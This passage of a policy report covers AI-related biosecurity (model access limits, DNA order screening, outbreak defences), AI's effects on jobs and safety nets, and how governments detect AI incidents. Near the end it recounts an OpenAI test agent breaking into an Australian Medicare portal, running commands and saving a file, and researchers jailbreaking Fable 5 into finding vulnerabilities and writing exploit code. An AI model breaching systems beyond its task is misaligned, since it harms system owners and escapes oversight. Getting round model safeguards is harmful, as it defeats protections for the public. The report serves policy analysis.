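Both companies limit who can use their models' full biological abilities. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, but vetted scientists can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4% of questions and Astra refused 29.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI supplies GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations.

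These limits let useful research continue, but they can be left off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with its contractors over 11 months. The report's headline findings show no sign that a contractor misused the gap, but a health system would be unwise to rely on such filters as its main protection.

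### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from companies or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. A supplier can screen an order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and checking the customer's identity. Unlike the other defences, screening takes place before an outbreak.

The United States made DNA screening compulsory for part of the market on 5 November 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop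 machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A single researcher's violation can count against a whole university, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The new policy is much stronger than the system it replaces, but it took a long time. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey treat that experiment as the start of a series of reactive steps in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The health department (HHS) published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in 2009 and issued the guidance a year later. The first rules for federally funded buyers followed in 2024. The new policy came 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect in October 2027, some 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. Toner thought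 the adaptation buffer for AI help with bioweapons had already begun in 2025.

The policy's weakest point is coverage, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the existing industry scheme "largely an honor system" and points out that a supplier who skips the checks may win the order. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall notes that the policy also leaves out the benchtop machines that laboratories already own (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting). NIST has to do most of the new work, but it may not get the funding its duties depend on.

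Congress could close the gaps in screening coverage. The Senate bill S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences too. A law would still apply mainly to the American market, but in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

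### Spotting an outbreak early

If an attacker got past these controls, the next defence would be to notice the disease quickly. In the early stages, an outbreak that starts with $N_0$ infections and doubles every $d$ days reaches

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

infections after $t$ days. If ten people catch a disease that doubles every week, there will be 320 infections after five weeks and 1,280 after seven. Noticing it two weeks earlier makes the outbreak four times smaller when the response begins.

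The United States now has a national system for testing sewage, which can reveal infections before patients see a doctor. It had no such system at the start of 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set one up that September. This was quick for a new surveillance system, but too slow for COVID-19, which had spread across the country months earlier.

Health systems are most vulnerable to an unfamiliar disease. Routine tests detect only pathogens chosen in advance, so the first sign of a new one may be a few patients whose illness their doctors can't explain. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could help, though someone still has to recognise what is dangerous. The start-up Radical Numerics says its AI model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, which would be useful in a small clinic if it works as claimed.

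American border agents can seize a suspicious biological sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

### Masks, vaccines and hospital beds

Good masks work against almost any disease that spreads through the air, even before anyone has identified it. In March 2020, American officials estimated that health workers would need 3.5 billion respirator masks over a year if the pandemic was severe, and the national stockpile had about 1% of that. The stockpile had given out most of its masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and nobody had fully replaced them.

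By January 2022 the stockpile held about 750 million masks, enough for about 11 weeks at that rate. The government then gave 400 million of them to the public. Factories need months to add production lines, and in a pandemic every country tries to buy masks at once. Masks also expire, so a stockpile is probably most vulnerable in the years between emergencies, when it is easy to stop paying for it. Reusable respirators would help, because one can protect a nurse for months.

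Vaccines and drugs, which planners call medical countermeasures, can be more effective but are usually specific to one disease. The United States says it has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so it is fairly well prepared for a known virus that many experts fear. For a new virus, there would be no stockpile of either. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial on 2 December, nearly 11 months later, which was extraordinarily fast by historical standards. In 2021, the G7 countries backed a plan to cut the time to 100 days.

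Even 100 days is a long time in an outbreak. Ten infections that doubled every week would become about 200,000 in that time. If masks and other precautions slowed the doubling to once every two weeks, there would be about 1,400. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a country can't rely on vaccines alone, however quickly it can make them. Meanwhile, in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. That first vaccine used mRNA, and such vaccines are particularly quick to make because manufacturers can switch to a new virus without rebuilding their factories.

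The last defence is to treat the people who fall ill. England's hospitals have little room to spare, with more than 90% of their general beds normally full in winter. In 2020, the health service and the army turned a London exhibition centre into a hospital in nine days, with space for up to 4,000 beds. It treated only a few dozen patients in the first wave, partly because other hospitals had expanded their own intensive care and partly because it lacked specialist nurses. A British nursing degree takes three years, and intensive care requires further training. Extra beds therefore do little good without staff, and a new disease may keep many staff off work.

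### Did the best-prepared countries do better against COVID-19?

In October 2019, NTI, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100, based on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, the state of their health systems, and some political and social risks. The United States came first with 83.5, and Britain came second with 77.9. COVID-19 tested the index directly within months. The United States recorded more deaths than any other country, and more per person than most other rich countries.

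Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between countries' scores and how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion for the OECD's mostly rich members. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the index failed to predict how well countries fared, and several found higher death rates in countries with higher scores.

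One defence of the index is that prepared countries count their dead more carefully. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with better scores recorded a larger share of their infections and deaths, which would make them look worse in official figures. These countries also tend to be richer and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more deadly for old people. These differences make a simple comparison of death rates misleading, but they don't show that preparation worked.

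The link between scores and deaths also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, measured it across major European Union countries and Britain using the correlation coefficient $r$, which runs from $-1$ (one quantity falls exactly as the other rises) to $1$ (the two rise together perfectly). Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person ($r = 0.52$). By the end of 2020, there was no correlation. By July 2021, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person ($r = -0.55$).

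If the last figure is right, differences in the scores could account for about 30% of the variation in death rates ($0.55^2$). But countries with better scores may simply have been rich enough to buy vaccines early, and Goldschmidt's sample was small. Comparing American states avoids some of the differences between countries, but the results are also mixed. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) tested two preparedness scores in three periods of 2020. In the first, states with higher scores reported more deaths. In the second, one of the scores was associated with lower excess mortality, and there were no other significant links.

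Another defence of the index is that it measures what a country could do, and governments don't always use what they have. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* treats the 2021 edition as a measure of baseline capacity rather than of decisions during the pandemic. This is reasonable, but it greatly limits what a government can learn from the scores about a sudden attack. The early evidence is the most relevant, because an attack would test the first weeks of a response, and high scores didn't help in those weeks. A better test would be a surprise exercise that measures how many days a city takes to identify an unknown disease and get masks to its nurses.

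### Why these defences take longer to build than a patch

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took much longer to test and manufacture than to design. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design two days after scientists published the virus's genome. Regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. In between, volunteers had to receive doses, researchers had to wait to see who fell ill, and manufacturers had to learn to make the vaccine in bulk. Nurses then had to inject people one at a time. By contrast, a software company can test a patch on thousands of computers overnight, and can usually restore the old version if the patch is faulty.

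AI is likely to help most with discovering medicines and vaccines, which was already the fast part of developing them. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to speed up this discovery, and will also try to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons. It has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. AI might also make trials and factories more efficient, but trials would still have to wait for volunteers' immune responses, which AI can't speed up.

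Since these defences take so long, most of the spare time has to come from starting before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals because they would help in a future pandemic whether it was natural or man-made. Masks and spare intensive-care nurses are equally useful in both cases. Even a government that doubts AI will ever help anyone make a bioweapon has good reason to pay for them, since another natural pandemic will come eventually. DNA screening does almost nothing against natural outbreaks, so the case for it depends on the risk of misuse. That makes it more important to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models.

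## Could workers and safety nets absorb a sudden loss of jobs?

AI could put many people out of work even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. The harm depends largely on how quickly the jobs disappear. If a country loses 5% of its jobs over 20 years, much of the change can happen as older workers retire and young people choose other careers. If it loses them in one year, many people have to look for work at once, while employers are cutting back.

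So far, nobody has observed AI causing a sudden loss of jobs. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in October that there was "no apparent impact on the job market", though she expected changes in the nature of work to accelerate. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. But they report a quick effect on some workers, with freelance writers' monthly earnings on one online platform falling by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

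### Reasons to expect gradual change

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the labour market slowly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that before a new AI capability can affect the economy, developers have to build products around it, companies have to reorganise their work, and both have to deal with regulation. They therefore doubt that AI will cause the rapid white-collar job losses that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of.

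American firms have adopted AI slowly. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. About 18% did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The bureau broadened its question between the first two dates, so only the last two figures are directly comparable. If adoption kept rising at the rate between those two, half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. But the survey counts small and large firms equally, so a few large employers could cut many jobs without changing the figure much.

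Even firms that use AI heavily may not finish much more work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, developers saved 180% more batches of changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

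The likely reason is that people still have to review and test the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a simple illustration, let $x$ be the amount of code and $h$ the amount of human review, with equal weight on each. Finished output $y$ is then

$$y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

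If $x$ and $h$ both start at 1, so does $y$. Tripling the code raises output by only 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because reviewers can't keep up.

This is a good explanation for a slow start, but change could still speed up later. If AI also learned to review code, so that $h$ tripled too, output would triple. The company might then need very few of its reviewers. Slow growth in output doesn't protect the people who write the code either. Eastwood says in *AI boosts worker productivity* that an obvious first step for managers is to make their teams smaller.

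AI has been improving at many workplace tasks broadly and steadily rather than in sudden jumps, according to MIT research described on MIT Sloan's *Productivity* page. This is another reason for calm, though AI's jump in hacking ability in April 2026 shows that there can be exceptions.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that some people are already losing work to AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a payroll provider for American firms, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then measured how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

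Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110% of their original young workforce instead of 89%. The shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%.$$

About half of the widely quoted 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, and the rest comes mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave them, so the gap doesn't mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

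Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but did not show the same pattern in occupations where users mostly have Claude help with their own work. This is what one would expect if AI were at least part of the cause.

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years. The managers expected the largest cut for entry-level staff, but they also expected to hire fewer experienced workers, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for them would rise. The researchers also asked each manager to imagine needing extra capacity, either for standardised tasks or for tasks that require judgement. Managers given the judgement tasks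 were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a new recruit. These are only stated intentions, but a firm can stop recruiting beginners almost immediately, without redundancy payments or bad publicity, and may not notice for years that it has nobody to promote.

### Is remote work the real cause?

Working from home could also explain why firms hire fewer beginners. Young employees learn faster and are easier to supervise when they sit near experienced colleagues, so a company with an empty office has less reason to take them on. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between how occupations rank on suitability for remote work and on exposure to AI. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians near the bottom.

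Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When they considered them together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

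The timing of the decline in junior hiring is also evidence against AI as the cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

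Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The table shows how much more slowly young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between them.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
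| Exposure to higher interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Controlling for remote work makes little difference to the gap, but controlling for education halves it. With all three controls, the margin of error runs from the exposed occupations trailing by about 19 points to leading by about 3, so the result could be due to chance. AI may also be replacing the sort of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect.

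The two teams may both be right, since they measured different things. Lambert and Schindler looked at how firms divide new jobs between junior and senior people, in data that end in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people have jobs, up to the middle of 2026. The gap they found grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, and remote work is a less natural explanation for this widening because most of the move to it happened in 2020. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they found a smaller one in national surveys than in ADP's data.

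If AI were shutting large numbers of graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should have jumped relative to other people's. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant increase of this kind. The reason, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, is that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees. In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed, according to New York Federal Reserve figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

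But an unemployment rate can miss some of the damage, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. In the same figures, 42% of recent graduates have jobs that don't normally need a degree, but that share has been around 40% for decades, so it isn't clear evidence of an AI shock either. AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to enter certain occupations, but nobody can yet tell how much of the difficulty is due to AI rather than other causes.

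### How a small national loss can ruin a town

A loss of jobs can be small in national figures and still do lasting damage. According to Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, perhaps two million Americans lost their jobs between 1999 and 2011 because of China's entry into the global trading system. That is about 14,000 a month, while US employers lay off nearly two million people in a typical month.

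The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied this "China shock" in a series of papers from 2013 on. They divided the mainland United States into 722 areas within which people commute to work, and measured how much each area's industries competed with America's growing imports from China. A town that made furniture was much more exposed than one that made aircraft. Imports could also have risen because American demand changed, so they used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the effect of its growing ability to export.

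The areas exposed to Chinese imports lost manufacturing jobs, and other local employers did not replace them quickly. Few people moved away. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2021 that these areas still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019, about a decade after the growth in Chinese imports had levelled off.

In 2025, they and other colleagues found that the number of jobs in these places had eventually recovered, mostly because young adults and immigrants took new jobs in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, often at low pay. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. A government that looked only at total employment would miss these lasting losses.

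AI may spread job losses more evenly across towns. Almost every town has clerks and accountants, while a single furniture factory may employ much of a town. A clerk in a large city also has other employers nearby. But some towns do depend on a call centre or an insurer's back office, and AI could replace that work in much less than 12 years.

### Who could find another job?

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) compares how exposed workers are to AI with how well they could cope if they lost their jobs. Its index of adaptive capacity covers 356 occupations and about 96% of the American workforce. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* lists the index's components.

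Savings let a person who loses a job wait for a suitable one instead of taking the first offer. Older workers generally find it harder to change careers. Transferable skills qualify a person for more kinds of jobs, and a dense local labour market has more employers within reach.

Manning and Aguirre's results are fairly encouraging. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Many are well-paid professionals with savings and useful skills. However, 6.1 million workers (4.2% of the workforce) are in occupations with high exposure and low capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative jobs. If a third of them lost their jobs, the losses would match those from the China shock.

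Manning and Aguirre stress that exposure to AI is not the same as job loss. But workers may be less adaptable in a sudden shock than they appear when assessed individually. A software developer could normally become a data analyst, but that is much harder if AI is reducing demand for both. An index of occupations can also miss differences between workers in the same occupation. A 23-year-old programmer has time to change careers but probably has few savings, and people of that age are the ones who now seem to be struggling.

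### Four ways to help

Governments already have several ways to support people who lose their jobs. The table describes American versions, which are less generous than those in much of Europe.

| Help | When it usually starts | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Two or three weeks after a claim | New graduates, most freelancers, people who have used up their benefits |
| Retraining | Months after the job loss, with higher pay later if at all | People who can't afford to study or don't qualify for good courses |
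| Wage insurance | When the person starts a lower-paid job | People who can't find a job, or never had one |
| Cash transfers | Two to three weeks after Congress acted in 2020 | People missing from tax records; students and other adult dependants in 2020 |

Unemployment insurance is the quickest existing form of help. In most states it lasts up to 26 weeks, and on average it replaces less than half of a person's wages. It is poorly suited to the current pattern, because graduates who cannot find work have usually not worked enough to qualify. Most of the freelance writers who lost income after ChatGPT came out would not have received it either.

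Unemployment insurance can also break down when too many people need it. In the spring of 2020, new weekly claims in the US rose from about 200,000 to over six million, and some people waited months for their money. Congress had to create a temporary programme for the self-employed. It also added a flat $600 to everyone's weekly benefit, partly because old state computers couldn't easily calculate a share of each person's wages.

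Help with looking for work is cheap and can get people off benefits sooner. In a trial in Nevada during the 2009 recession, the state required randomly chosen claimants to meet staff who checked their eligibility and helped them look for jobs. These claimants spent about three weeks less on benefits than others. Denmark also offers such help, along with training, and Hindustan Times says the country's policies have been proved to shorten unemployment.

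These programmes may work less well when many people need them at once. In 235 areas of France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young, educated jobseekers who got intensive help. Those who got help were more likely to find a stable job within eight months, but partly at the expense of those who got none, especially where jobs were scarce. An adviser can help someone compete for a vacancy, but if AI has halved the number of vacancies, most jobseekers will still not get one.

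Trials of retraining have had very mixed results. One large American trial, which began in 2011, covered 28 areas and over 34,000 jobseekers. Those who could get funding for training as well as personal help earned no more over the next 30 months than those who got only personal help. Programmes that train people for particular local employers have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of several such programmes and found earnings gains of over 10%. But these programmes select applicants carefully, so they might not work for everyone in a town that had lost its main employer.

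Retraining also has the slack problem described earlier in this report. If AI acquires a skill one year into a two-year course, the student finishes with debts and no advantage. Courses for jobs that depend on physical presence or personal care are probably safer, though many of these jobs pay less than the office work people would be leaving.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. A US scheme for people aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $38,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above and below the age cutoff. The older group returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, probably enough more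 for the scheme to pay for itself. An earlier Canadian trial of a similar payment found a much smaller effect on employment.

Wage insurance may therefore suit the clerical workers Manning and Aguirre worry about most, if other jobs exist. It doesn't help graduates looking for a first job, because they have no old wage to compare with a new one.

Cash transfers can reach far more people. In 2020, the US government sent about 80 million payments within three weeks of passing a law, since it already had people's bank details from their tax returns. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. On average, recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group and did not find clearly better jobs. This suggests that cash helps people cover their living costs but does little to get them into better work.

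Its main disadvantage is cost. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year, while paying the same amount to only the 6.1 million most vulnerable workers would cost about $73 billion. Georgieva also warns that AI could erode the tax base by reducing labour income. Governments that rely on taxing wages would then have less money just as more people needed it. Hindustan Times suggests taxing unusually high corporate profits, land and natural resources instead.

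### Benefits that start automatically

Much of the delay in responding to a crisis comes from politicians having to notice the problem, agree on a response and pass a law. They can do most of this work in advance by passing a law that starts payments automatically when unemployment rises above a set threshold.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed such a trigger in 2019. It takes the average unemployment rate over the last three months and compares it with the lowest three-month average of the previous year. If $\bar{u}_t$ is the average in month $t$, payments begin when

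$$\bar{u}_t - \min(\bar{u}_{t-1}, \ldots, \bar{u}_{t-12}) \ge 0.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.2% when companies begin replacing office staff with AI agents. The table shows what might happen.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Rise above the low | Payments begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.23% | 0.03 | No |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.37% | 0.17 | No |
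| 3 | 5.0% | 4.63% | 0.43 | No |
| 4 | 5.4% | 5.00% | 0.80 | Yes |

Statisticians would publish the figure for the fourth month early in the fifth, and people could have money a few weeks later if the government had their details ready. By then, about two million more Americans would be unemployed. A rule based on a single month's rate would trigger payments a month earlier but raise more false alarms. Even Sahm's rule signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, and none followed.

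A national trigger would miss a slow or local shock. If a town loses 5,000 of its 100,000 jobs, its unemployment rate may rise by about five percentage points, while the national rate rises by about 0.003 points. The decline in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found would not set off the trigger either. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of their sample, and the fall in exposed occupations eliminated about 6% of that age group's jobs. Even if every lost job had added one person to the unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.6 points over three and a half years, or under 0.2 points a year.

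Governments could add triggers for particular areas and age groups. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is both high and higher than in recent years. Under one version of the rule, the rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% above its level in the same period of either of the two previous years. If a state's rate jumped from 4% to 8% and stayed there, the extension would end after about two years because the rate would no longer be higher than in the previous two years. The areas that lost factories to China needed help for far longer. A better rule for a lasting AI shock would continue the benefits until employment recovered.

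Requiring people to prove that AI had taken their jobs would also be a mistake. The American programme for workers hurt by trade required each group to apply and show that trade was responsible, which delayed help and left many people out. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that when Chinese imports per worker rose, disability payments in an area rose over 30 times as much as payments from the programme. Proving that AI was responsible would be even harder, because economists with hundreds of millions of hiring records can't agree on how much of the decline in junior jobs it has caused. Aid triggered by job losses would help a clerk whether her employer had replaced her with AI, moved her work abroad or gone bankrupt.

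## Can governments notice an AI emergency and act in time?

A law can start unemployment payments automatically because statisticians count the unemployed every month. Nobody keeps a similar count of AI agents that break into computers. Governments often learn of such a break-in from the company that built the agent, which must first notice it and then choose to disclose it.

To act in time, a government needs information about what has happened, legal authority to intervene, experts who can judge how serious the problem is, and ways to coordinate with other agencies and countries. Two cases from June 2026 show how easily one of these can be missing. Australia took 84 days to learn that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The United States turned off one of the world's most capable models three days after its release, based on evidence the developer thought trivial.

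### An email to a public inbox

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and saved a small test file on the server.

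The agent seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. But Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past agent runs that began after the attack on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox for reports of security flaws.

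| What had to happen | Dates | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| The prime minister's office hears about it | 15 to 19 September | 4 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

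More than half of the 98 days passed before OpenAI itself knew. The company said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a similar explanation to a parliamentary inquiry in October, but admitted that the company should have warned the Australians sooner, even with partial information.

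The government's own delays were shorter, but they would matter in a faster emergency. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and nobody at Services Australia saw it until a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon. Staff began validating it after the weekend. They took the portal offline the same day they confirmed the flaw, but rated the incident low impact and planned to tell the minister's office at a regular catch-up. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026, heard nothing for nine days. Someone in the minister's office then suggested informing it, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

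The low rating was reasonable. The deputy prime minister later called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and staff would probably have moved faster if patients' records had leaked. But staff could only learn how serious the breach was by investigating, and they had no reason to investigate until OpenAI wrote to them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach otherwise. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the government's investigation would also look at why its systems had missed the breach.

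By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. No government could have done this search by itself, because the records are OpenAI's.

### Who has to report an incident?

Most information about a misbehaving agent starts inside a company, so a government must either rely on companies to volunteer it or require them to report it. The United States still relies mainly on voluntary reporting. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would change this have stalled in Congress.

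In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised to find and fix security problems, but the accord is voluntary, sets no deadlines, and doesn't require them to report these problems to regulators. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a way to report incidents, but the force is not a regulator and cannot make anyone use it.

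Some states and the European Union have gone further. The table shows when each set of rules would have required a report on the Medicare breach if it had applied and the reporting period had started on 11 August.

| Rules | Start date | Deadline | Report due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 16 August |
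| California's frontier AI law | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 26 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 14 August |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None | Never |

None of these rules would clearly have helped Australia. New York's law had not taken effect, and the European rules are meant to protect Europeans. California's law would probably not have covered the breach, because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured. Many other AI laws don't address emergencies. For example, an Illinois law, also in force since 1 January 2026, covers employers who use AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

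Even New York's three-day deadline would have brought the warning only 27 days earlier, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. The three days begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a company still "validating" the facts could arguably wait longer. A strict reporting law would therefore work much better alongside the kind of monitoring that would have caught the agent in June.

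Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. The government may also introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### How the United States turned off Fable 5

The American government had much less trouble acting quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

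The government heard about their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the result a "global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

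The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

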